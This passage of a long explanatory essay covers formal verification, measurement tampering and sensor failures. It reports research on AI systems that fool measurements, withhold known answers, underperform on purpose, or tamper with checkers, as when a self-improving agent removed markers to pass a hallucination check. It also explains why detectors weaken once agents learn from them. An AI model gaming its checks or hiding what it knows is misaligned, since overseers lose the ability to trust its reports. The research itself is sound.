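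An agent that keeps learning breaks that assumption by itself. Delgrange imagines a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. The measured error is accurate only for the corridor, and the robot prefers the shortcut partly because its model is wrong there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat rarely visited routes as uncertified and update the error bounds as data arrive, but does not test this.

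### Whether this deserves to be called a guarantee

Researchers disagree about what these results guarantee. Quanta Magazine reports that testing alone cannot provide guarantees and that Mitra's team can provide them. But in the same article Mitra calls the part about the network a "statistical guarantee", and those statistics come from testing. Hsieh and colleagues are more cautious. They think it makes no sense to prove anything mathematical about a camera when nobody understands how it depends on its surroundings, and they warn against reading their compliance rates as probabilities of safety.

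Others object to the form of the result. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract gives no measure of safety when the network fails to meet it, as real networks sometimes do. Păsăreanu and colleagues prefer a probability for the whole system, since both the environment and the network's errors are partly random. Peper and colleagues find fixed error bounds and a single known distribution too rigid for a changing environment. Stating a probability at least makes weak results visible. For example, one method in the survey guarantees 75% safety for a simulated racing car, a level that would be unacceptable on a road.

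The word "guarantee" seems fair for a conditional statement such as "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of trips are safe if the images come from the same distribution as the test images". Like the tank theorem, this is a guarantee about the world, but its premise is harder to check because nobody can confirm today that next month's images will resemble last month's. For TaxiNet, a change in lighting multiplied the computed risk by 18. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, told Quanta Magazine that most errors come from things engineers wrongly think they know.

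The methods also differ in how much work has to be redone when developers retrain the network, which they do whenever they get more data. A perception contract's proof covers only the controller and the vehicle's motion, so it still holds, and testers only need to measure the network's compliance again. With probability tables, they have to repeat the measurements and rerun the model checker. The generative method includes the network's weights in the proof, so engineers have to prove everything again when the weights change.

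## Experiments on AI systems that can alter their own measurements

TaxiNet's training did not reward it for fooling the people who measured its errors. But if an AI system is rewarded whenever its measurements look good, and its actions can change those measurements, it can earn the reward by making them show a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. Researchers call this measurement tampering. A system that can predict which plans will fool a sensor may already contain the information that the sensor will be wrong, which its owner needs. Several experiments have tried to extract that information.

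### The diamond and the two reporters

The Alignment Research Center described the problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through cameras. If someone steals the diamond and hacks the cameras, the owner still sees a diamond.

Suppose one part of the system, the predictor, predicts the video that a planned series of actions will produce. To do this well, it needs an internal model of what happens in the vault. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owner trains the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

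This training could produce a "direct translator", which finds the part of the predictor's model that stands for the diamond and reports what it contains. It could also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays and the camera works | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
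| A thief takes the diamond and the camera works | An empty vault | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, where the trainers would believe the video. If the trainers include such cases, they will mark the human simulator right and the direct translator wrong. If they leave them out, both reporters get a perfect score, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), raises the concern that a search for any mapping that fits the data will find the human simulator.

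More cameras would help, and ARC recommends having many independent sensors. But ARC does not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat them all, and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Better-informed trainers would help in a similar way. A human simulator trained by experts would simulate experts, so it would be wrong less often, but it would still be wrong whenever the experts were fooled. That improvement could matter a great deal in practice, but ARC is looking for training methods that work even in the worst case.

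Unlike the case of the gauge that read 10 cm low, this problem may be solvable, because the reporter receives more than the video. The predictor has access to the actions that led up to the video, and its internal state may differ between a faked picture and a genuine one. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal that uses this difference. The proposal takes two worlds with identical observations, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, and rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with a difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

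ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. De Blanc faced a similar translation problem in his corridor example, but here the model to be translated is inside a neural network.

### A benchmark with hidden answers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for experiments on measurement tampering. Each example describes some actions and comes with several yes-or-no measurements. The researchers know the true outcome but withhold it from the detector during training.

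| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | How all measurements can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | One action removes the diamond and others make the checks pass |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The AI forges the evidence |
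| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewriting step adds if the condition holds | Other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | The results of test cases | A wrong function passes every test |

A function that should add two numbers, for example, could instead double the first one and still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. In the stories, the language model GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, so that outcome is only GPT-4's label for a piece of fiction.

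Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and a harder untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. This imitates an AI system whose behaviour people understand early on but not later. When all the measurements in an untrusted example are good, Roger and colleagues call it a real positive if the outcome is also good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. A detector scores every example, and its grade is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives a grade of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

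Most of the detection methods start with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The most successful method trains the probe to tell trusted examples from ones whose measurements disagree. If the hardness check passes and the other two fail, for example, something has probably interfered, but fooled only some of the measurements. The researchers then test whether the probe also recognises tampering that fooled all of them.

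On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines, which only trained the model further on the available measurements. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how these four methods compare with a probe trained on the true outcomes. They report in the results section that all four perform well below the probe, but in the summary table that the four come close to it.

Later figures suggest that "close" is a fair description of the best method. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give the original scores for probing for evidence of tampering as 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. When they reran the method, it scored 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect that random starting values and data order explain the difference, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. The change on the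 stories is large enough that small differences between methods on this benchmark probably mean little.

These grades are easier to interpret if we fix how many fakes a detector may let through. The following figures make the simplifying assumption that scores for real and fake positives form bell curves of equal spread.

| Grade | Real successes rejected in order to block 95% of fakes |
| --- | --- |
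| 0.5 (guessing) | 95% |
| 0.86 (stories, 2023) | 55% |
| 0.95 (diamonds, 2023) | 25% |
| 0.961 (stories, 2025) | 20% |
| 0.985 (diamonds, 2025) | 8% |

In the untrusted diamond training data, one in five examples with perfect measurements was fake. A detector with a grade of 0.95 would reduce this to about one in 60, but would also discard a quarter of the real successes. That makes it a useful filter for choosing which behaviour to reward, but a rather poor one for guarding an actual diamond.

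Setting the cut-off is also hard, because in practice nobody has labelled fakes. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the unlabelled scores and chose a cut-off meant to let 5% of the fakes through. Their two best probes on the diamonds let through 3.8% and 3.5%, so this method can work when the two groups are well separated.

The results on the other datasets were less encouraging. On the text properties, the best probes beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines, though the model could hardly predict even the test results. Neither dataset contains failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, so the best method had little to learn from. The method would have the same trouble with a system that tampers only when sure to succeed.

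In the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples, where the truth is known, scored well below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank fakes above real successes. The feature they had learned from those examples tended to give the wrong answer on others.

The best probe failed on a variant of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues explain that the probe may learn to predict whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether tampering occurred, and the two answers differ when a fake succeeds. This is the human simulator problem, which the method was designed to avoid. Training the whole model, instead of only a probe, to predict the evidence worked much better, with grades of 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions.

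### What the hidden answers allow

Because Roger and colleagues knew the true outcomes, they could count the detector's mistakes, which the owner of a real vault cannot do. To test how the detectors handled some kinds of change, they left a quarter of the harder actions out of the training data. The detectors did about as well on programs that used the omitted actions. This is modest evidence that the probes had learned something more general than a list of tricks, although the same people wrote all the tricks.

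The experiment gives stronger evidence that a method fails than that it works. If a detector confuses the auditor's opinion with the truth in a simple story, it has a real fault. Success shows only that the detector works on tampering the researchers put into the data, with no system trying to evade it. Roger and colleagues list this among the main limitations.

Suppose there are 20 equally common ways to tamper with a measurement, and a detector always catches 19 and always misses the other. Its measured catch rate is 95%. If an agent then trains for reward and gets none when the detector flags tampering, it will tend to stop using the 19 methods and keep the one that works. The catch rate then falls to zero, although the detector has not changed. A test on past data gives a reasonable estimate of future errors when the problem is a shadow on a camera, but at best a starting point when an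 agent learns from the detector's outputs.

### Training two classifiers to disagree

Daniels and colleagues addressed the two reporters more directly. If "the diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate it is there" both fit the trusted data perfectly, one can try to learn both and choose between them afterwards. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers to match the labels on the trusted data. It then finds the unlabeled, untrusted examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples.

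The tampering experiments also used the fact that the error goes only one way. When the two classifiers disagree, the one that follows the measurements should answer "yes" and the one that follows the truth should answer "no". This makes it possible to tell them apart without labelled examples of faked measurements.

ACE came within 0.01 of the best probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the baselines on the stories, though it did not beat the probe on either. Its advantage is that it ignores the measurements on untrusted examples, so it could still work against an agent that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But someone has to assume in advance how often the two classifiers should disagree, and Daniels and colleagues found that the results depend on this choice. The classifiers may also learn to agree on every trusted program but disagree elsewhere about something irrelevant, such as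 the length of the code.

### Reading answers from a model's activations

Work from 2026 has asked how much of what a language model knows can be read from its activations when its answers are false. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For language models it works as follows:

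1. Collect multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. For each question, record the activations at the correct option and subtract the average of those at the wrong options.
3. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For a new question, see which option's activations point furthest in that direction.

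Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The method still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing. It also worked on models trained to underperform on purpose. After a procedure that removes knowledge from a model, the rate fell to the level seen on questions the model could never answer, so the method can help distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that lacks it.

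The models also seem to use this signal. When Dingeto added the direction to the activations of a wrong option, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the direction was random. Most of these interventions had no effect, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain an answer that its output conceals, but it does not settle the vault problem. On an exam question, the correct answer is also the one a well-informed person would give, so the experiment cannot show which the direction represents. Telling them apart requires cases like the fake positives, where the experimenter knows the truth but an ordinary observer would be fooled. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

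*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the answers of 19 language models while they were writing them. The text that followed became less predictable to every model. Many went off course and some repaired the answer without comment, but almost none reported that anything had interfered. When a model did mention the oddity, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better. The rise in unpredictability need not mean that the models knew about the tampering, since strange text is hard to predict whatever caused it. An operator who relied on these models to report interference with their own output would rarely hear of it.

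### Self-improvement judged by test scores

Agents that rewrite their own code have a more direct opportunity to tamper, because they may be able to change the code that produces their measurements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for today's agents. For example, a new testing tool may help one model and confuse another, and nobody knows how to prove from axioms which will happen. Their system instead tries each rewrite and measures the result.

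The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and editable code around it. In each round, an agent from the archive studies the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores are more likely to produce the next copy, but every agent has some chance because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later.

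After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. On another benchmark, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Runs without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse.

The conclusion is about test scores. To connect those scores to anything else, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score means better coding ability, and that a system that codes better is also better at improving itself. This is plausible for programming tasks with hidden tests, where the easiest way to pass is usually to solve the problem.

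A smaller experiment tested "tool hallucination", in which an agent claims to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it hasn't. A checking program scored the agents by looking for special markers in their records. One version raised its score honestly. Another scored highly by removing the markers, so the checker couldn't detect the fault that remained. This version, which arose through ordinary trial and selection, is like the tank controller that adjusts its gauge. Agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code. Hiding the code is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee honest scores, because an agent that receives a score after every change can learn something about the checker from the scores alone.

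Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach is a stronger measure. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a single fixed language model rewrites both the code it uses to play text-based games and the procedure for rewriting that code. The outermost layer stays frozen, and the agent cannot alter the scoring or the division of tasks into training and test sets. Under these restrictions, it still gained between 15 and 39 percentage points on four moderately hard games, but nothing on a game that was too hard for the model. An agent can therefore improve without control over its own scoring. However, a frozen score can still be a bad score, and the agent may find a way to earn points that the game's designers did not intend.

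Self-improving programs have long depended on people outside the program. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### Judges that improve along with the agents

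A fixed benchmark stops being useful once agents solve most of it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judges evolve along with the agents. Their system builds on the Huxley Gödel Machine, which kept the benchmark fixed but changed how the search chooses an agent to modify. An agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley machine pools the results of the agent and all its descendants. If one agent solves 50% of tasks but its line averages 40%, and another solves 45% but its line averages 55%, the Huxley machine favours the second agent's line.

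The Red Queen machine divides its search into periods, and one frozen judge scores all the agents' work in each period. During the period, the system also develops rival judges and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. A rival replaces the judge at the end of the period only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so that it never mixes scores from different judges.

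A short argument limits how much harm a replacement can do. Let Q be a judge's true score on the anchor, and suppose that each estimate of Q is off by at most η. The new judge has the higher estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a new judge can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. This limit covers one replacement. If the system makes fresh estimates each time, small losses can add up over many replacements.

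The results are most convincing for programming, where the search used a judge of code alongside the usual tests. The best agent passed 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluation. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% at the same reasoning effort without either search's improvements.

For scientific papers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5%, up from 21.8%. This result is weaker because the panel's verdict is itself a reading. The judges are anchored to past decisions to accept or reject papers, so the system's "ground truth" here is the opinion of earlier reviewers. The judges are also promoted based on how well they judge those past papers, but they then grade papers from agents whose survival depends on pleasing a judge. Roger and colleagues' detectors faced the same change when they moved from trusted to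 untrusted examples.

Iacob and colleagues try to correct for this. When a judge is replaced, the machine-written papers it had accepted become test cases, and later judges are rewarded for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine-written papers, whereas earlier reviewers had favoured machine-written ones. But the correction counts every one of those acceptances as a mistake, and some of the papers may have deserved acceptance.

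## Accidents and defects in systems that met their specifications

Misleading sensor readings have also caused fatal accidents with ordinary machines, which, unlike the AI systems in those experiments, had nothing to gain from a false reading. In the following accidents, the software met its requirements or came close.

| Accident | Reading | World state it stood for | Assumption that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
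| Lufthansa flight 2904, Warsaw, 1993 | Compression of both main landing gear legs, or fast-turning wheels | The aircraft is on the ground | An aircraft on the ground soon compresses both legs or spins its wheels |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable cause) | A signal from a magnetic sensor in a leg | The leg has touched the ground | Only touchdown sets off the sensor |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The angle shown by one sensor | The angle between the wing and the oncoming air | The sensor is accurate, or the pilots will correct for it within seconds |

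### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 slows on the runway using wheel brakes, reverse thrust from its engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Reverse thrust or full spoilers in flight could cause a crash, so a computer blocks both until its readings indicate a landing. The spoilers could deploy fully only if both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning at 72 knots. Reverse thrust was available only if both legs were compressed.

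The crew had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The touchdown was so light that the left leg did not compress "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing" (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, 1994). On a wet runway, wheels can also slide without spinning up. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on about 9 seconds late. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 700 m in that time, a quarter of Warsaw's 2,800 m runway.

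The sensors correctly reported that the left leg was uncompressed. In the four-variable model, the relation IN held, but compression was a poor choice of quantity to monitor. The rule was also circular, because spoilers put weight on the legs, and the computer would not deploy them until there was weight on the legs.

The software followed its requirements, which were meant, with good reason, to prevent reverse thrust in flight. In 1991, reverse thrust activated in the air on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. A looser rule for detecting a landing would have helped at Warsaw but made this kind of accident more likely.

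Investigators established the delay and the reason for it, but how much it contributed to the crash is less certain. The commission attributed the crash to the crew's decisions after the windshear warning, and added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complains that most discussion of such accidents lacks the numbers needed to judge whether a computer's behaviour mattered. In this accident it probably did, given the 700 m.

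### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

Mars Polar Lander fell silent as it descended to Mars in December 1999. It could not transmit data on the way down, so investigators had to work from tests on Earth. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives this as the most likely sequence:

1. The lander unfolded its three legs while it was still hanging from its parachute. The movement briefly set off the magnetic sensor in at least one leg.
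2. The software counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored that result.
3. At 40 m above the surface, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and shut down the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

The board established from tests of several sets of legs that unfolding them produces false signals. It also established that the software would have stored these signals, but not that this destroyed the lander. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the evidence as "compelling" but notes that no flight data support it. The board could not rule out other causes, such as a loss of control or a landing site too rough to survive.

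The software met the software requirements but not the system requirements, which forbade any use of the touchdown readings until the lander was close to the surface. The software requirements omitted this rule. Neither document explained that the rule guarded against false signals, and the board suspected that the programmers might have noticed the omission if they had known the reason.

A proof that the program met the software requirements could have succeeded. An attempt to prove that it met the system requirement would have failed at the stored signal, and an engineer would probably have found the fault. Formal verification might therefore have saved this lander, but only if someone had chosen to verify the program against the system requirement.

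The touchdown sensors had faulty wiring during a test that included unfolding the legs. Engineers corrected the wiring and repeated the touchdown part of the test, but not the unfolding, so testing missed the fault.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, a control function that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

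On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Investigators agree on the false readings and MCAS's role, but not on why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

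MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) discusses the nine factors that Indonesian investigators said contributed to the Lion Air crash. The investigators found that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements. One sensor was enough because Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as "Major", which ranks below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". That classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

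The sensor assumption therefore depended on a second assumption, about people. Although Boeing had written this second assumption down, reviewers did not doubt it. It matched industry guidelines, and the regulator accepted it.

The aircraft was also supposed to alert the crew when its two sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled the alert correctly. As a result, mechanics working on the aircraft after an earlier flight lacked information that could have led them to the bad sensor. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It doesn't have to identify which sensor is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

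### Verified software and its surroundings

This problem can also occur in programs that have no physical sensors. In a proof about a server program, the "world" is the processor, the operating system and the network, and the program's readings are the messages and error codes it receives from them.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each lets several servers keep consistent data even if messages between them are lost. The team reviewed code and ran tests, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

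| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The "shim" layer, unverified code between the proved program and the operating system | 11 | The network delivers a message twice, and the data become inconsistent |
| The specification | 3 | A missing condition lets a faulty program pass |
| The verification tools | 2 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for protocol bugs.

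One of Verdi's bugs closely resembles the stuck gauge. After a crash, a server restores its data from a saved file. If the server could not open the file, it restarted without the data, as if no file existed. But opening a file can also fail for a temporary reason, such as a shortage of memory. The proof could not show that the reading "could not open" can occur when a saved file exists.

A specification can also require too little. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, raises the question of whether a specification requires a repeated request to take effect at most once. If it doesn't, a bank's server could satisfy the specification and still make the same payment twice.

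Because the bugs clustered at the edges of the proofs, Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these edges. It can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, allow a cleaner test of what a proof achieves. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where it rearranges code to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered, and about six years of processor time spent testing its latest version found no case of wrong code.

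They did find errors in parts of earlier versions of CompCert that the proof did not cover. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction for PowerPC processors containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. CompCert's model of the processor had no limit on the size of that number, because its developers assumed that the next tool, the assembler, would reject anything too large. In this case testers could see that the assumption held, which is unusual. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the only harm was a program that failed to compile.

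### Proofs on a large scale

Until recently, such proofs took experts years, so there were few verified programs to study, but AI has changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs such tests on these libraries. The team turned each test's expected result into a formal statement, and Claude wrote a proof that the statement holds for every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test can try only some of them. Rocq, a proof checker, verified the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry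 Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test entry points. For each, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One bug, in the widely used XML library libexpat, made the library write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs, a type of fault that attackers often exploit.

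The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the machine:

- The processor behaves like the team's model of a RISC-V chip, and its hardware does not malfunction.
- Linux behaves like the team's model of it, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The program runs as a single thread and contains its own copy of every library it uses.

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with shared libraries. The proofs therefore cover different compiled programs from the ones on most computers. The bug fixes apply more widely than the guarantee, because a mistake in the source code usually affects every type of processor.

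Other teams are closing part of this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Programs that use glibc are considerably harder to verify than those that use musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's proofs. One glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while its musl counterpart has 14. Leip's theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that certain requests for memory always succeed, although on a real system they fail when memory runs short. The theorem also still holds if the program crashes before its main part begins.

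In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the unmodified code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, for ARM processors. Among other things, they proved that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The AI-written proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe the processor. Reviewers don't have to read the proofs, but it is still hard to notice that one sentence is missing from 26,000 lines, like the one about the lander's touchdown readings.

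The software that runs a verified program can also fail. In an experiment described on the blog kirancodes.me, Claude attacked a version of zlib, a compression library, that its developers had verified in the proof language Lean. In about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, Claude found one memory fault, which was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. In another case, two companies announced in October 2025 that they were verifying the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that this work had established strong properties of only certain parts.

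### Whether the specification is the right one

A library that reads a spreadsheet and returns the wrong total for every column can still meet the requirement "does not crash." Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, so a proof based on fuzz tests will usually miss them.

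Stronger specifications still need to be checked against what they describe. The Anthropic team also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python. The proof doesn't show that the description matches the Python people use, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the several hundred disagreements turned out to be known edge cases.

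In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026 they had covered about 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

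Tests like these check a software model much as calibration checks a gauge, and a computer can compare two programs a million times overnight. Engineers can't land an A320 a million times in the rain to find out when its landing gear compresses. The assumptions behind verified software are therefore much easier to check than those behind a verified vehicle, and success with software is weaker evidence about vehicles than the number of proofs might suggest.

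AI is making proofs easier to produce faster than it is making specifications easier to review. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He argues that readers used to trust the phrase because a researcher's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, and that this no longer works when a machine can produce proofs in bulk. Naming the property would have helped in all of the cases above. For example, a reader told that "the reversers deploy only when both legs are compressed", rather than that "the braking software is correct", can ask whether both legs always compress on landing.

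### How much harm proofs prevent

Investigators write reports about crashes, and rarely about landings that went well because someone had stated an assumption correctly. Accident reports are good evidence about which assumptions fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often proofs prevent failures. For example, if 1,000 verified systems had ten failures between them, all from false assumptions, the ten reports would be the same whether proofs had prevented ten other failures or ten thousand.

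Estimating the benefit of proofs requires a comparison with similar systems that have none. Fonseca and colleagues made a rough comparison. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, while many are known in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that they should have compared how reliable the software from each method is for the same resources. The unverified systems may have had less effort spent on them.

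The CompCert study comes closer, because it tested every compiler on the same kind of random programs. It supports the claim that a proof can nearly eliminate errors in the part of a system it covers. But it counts compiler errors on artificial programs rather than accidents, and it doesn't consider the effort the proof required.

Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports finding bugs in several implementations of Raft, a formally specified protocol for keeping servers in agreement. It also asserts that starting without a specification would lead to "many orders of magnitude more bugs", but gives no count. The hundreds of bugs Anthropic found are firmer evidence, since years of fuzz testing had missed them. But Claude may have found some of them by reading the code rather than through the proofs. When Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to look for logic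 bugs, the simplest worked best. Running the same model on the same 123 libraries for the same number of hours, with and without requiring a proof, would answer Jones's question for this kind of software.

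## Measurements designed to resist a dishonest device

The sensor on the Lion Air 737 read 21 degrees too high by accident. Measuring is harder when the people who control an instrument would gain from a false reading, as a country might if it has promised to dismantle its nuclear warheads but secretly wants to keep some.

Suppose an inspector has to confirm from her office that the water in the tank stays below 90 cm. The owner controls the gauge, the computer and the connection to her office, and wants to overfill the tank. When she receives a reading of 60 cm, she has to establish that it came unaltered from that gauge and that the water is actually at 60 cm. Cryptography is very good for the first task but contributes almost nothing to the second. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (Haider and Rinner, 2018) counts sensor data as trustworthy if nobody has altered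 it (integrity), it comes from the stated sensor (authenticity) and it is recent (freshness). Readings from a stuck gauge can meet all three conditions.

### Sensors that "cannot lie"

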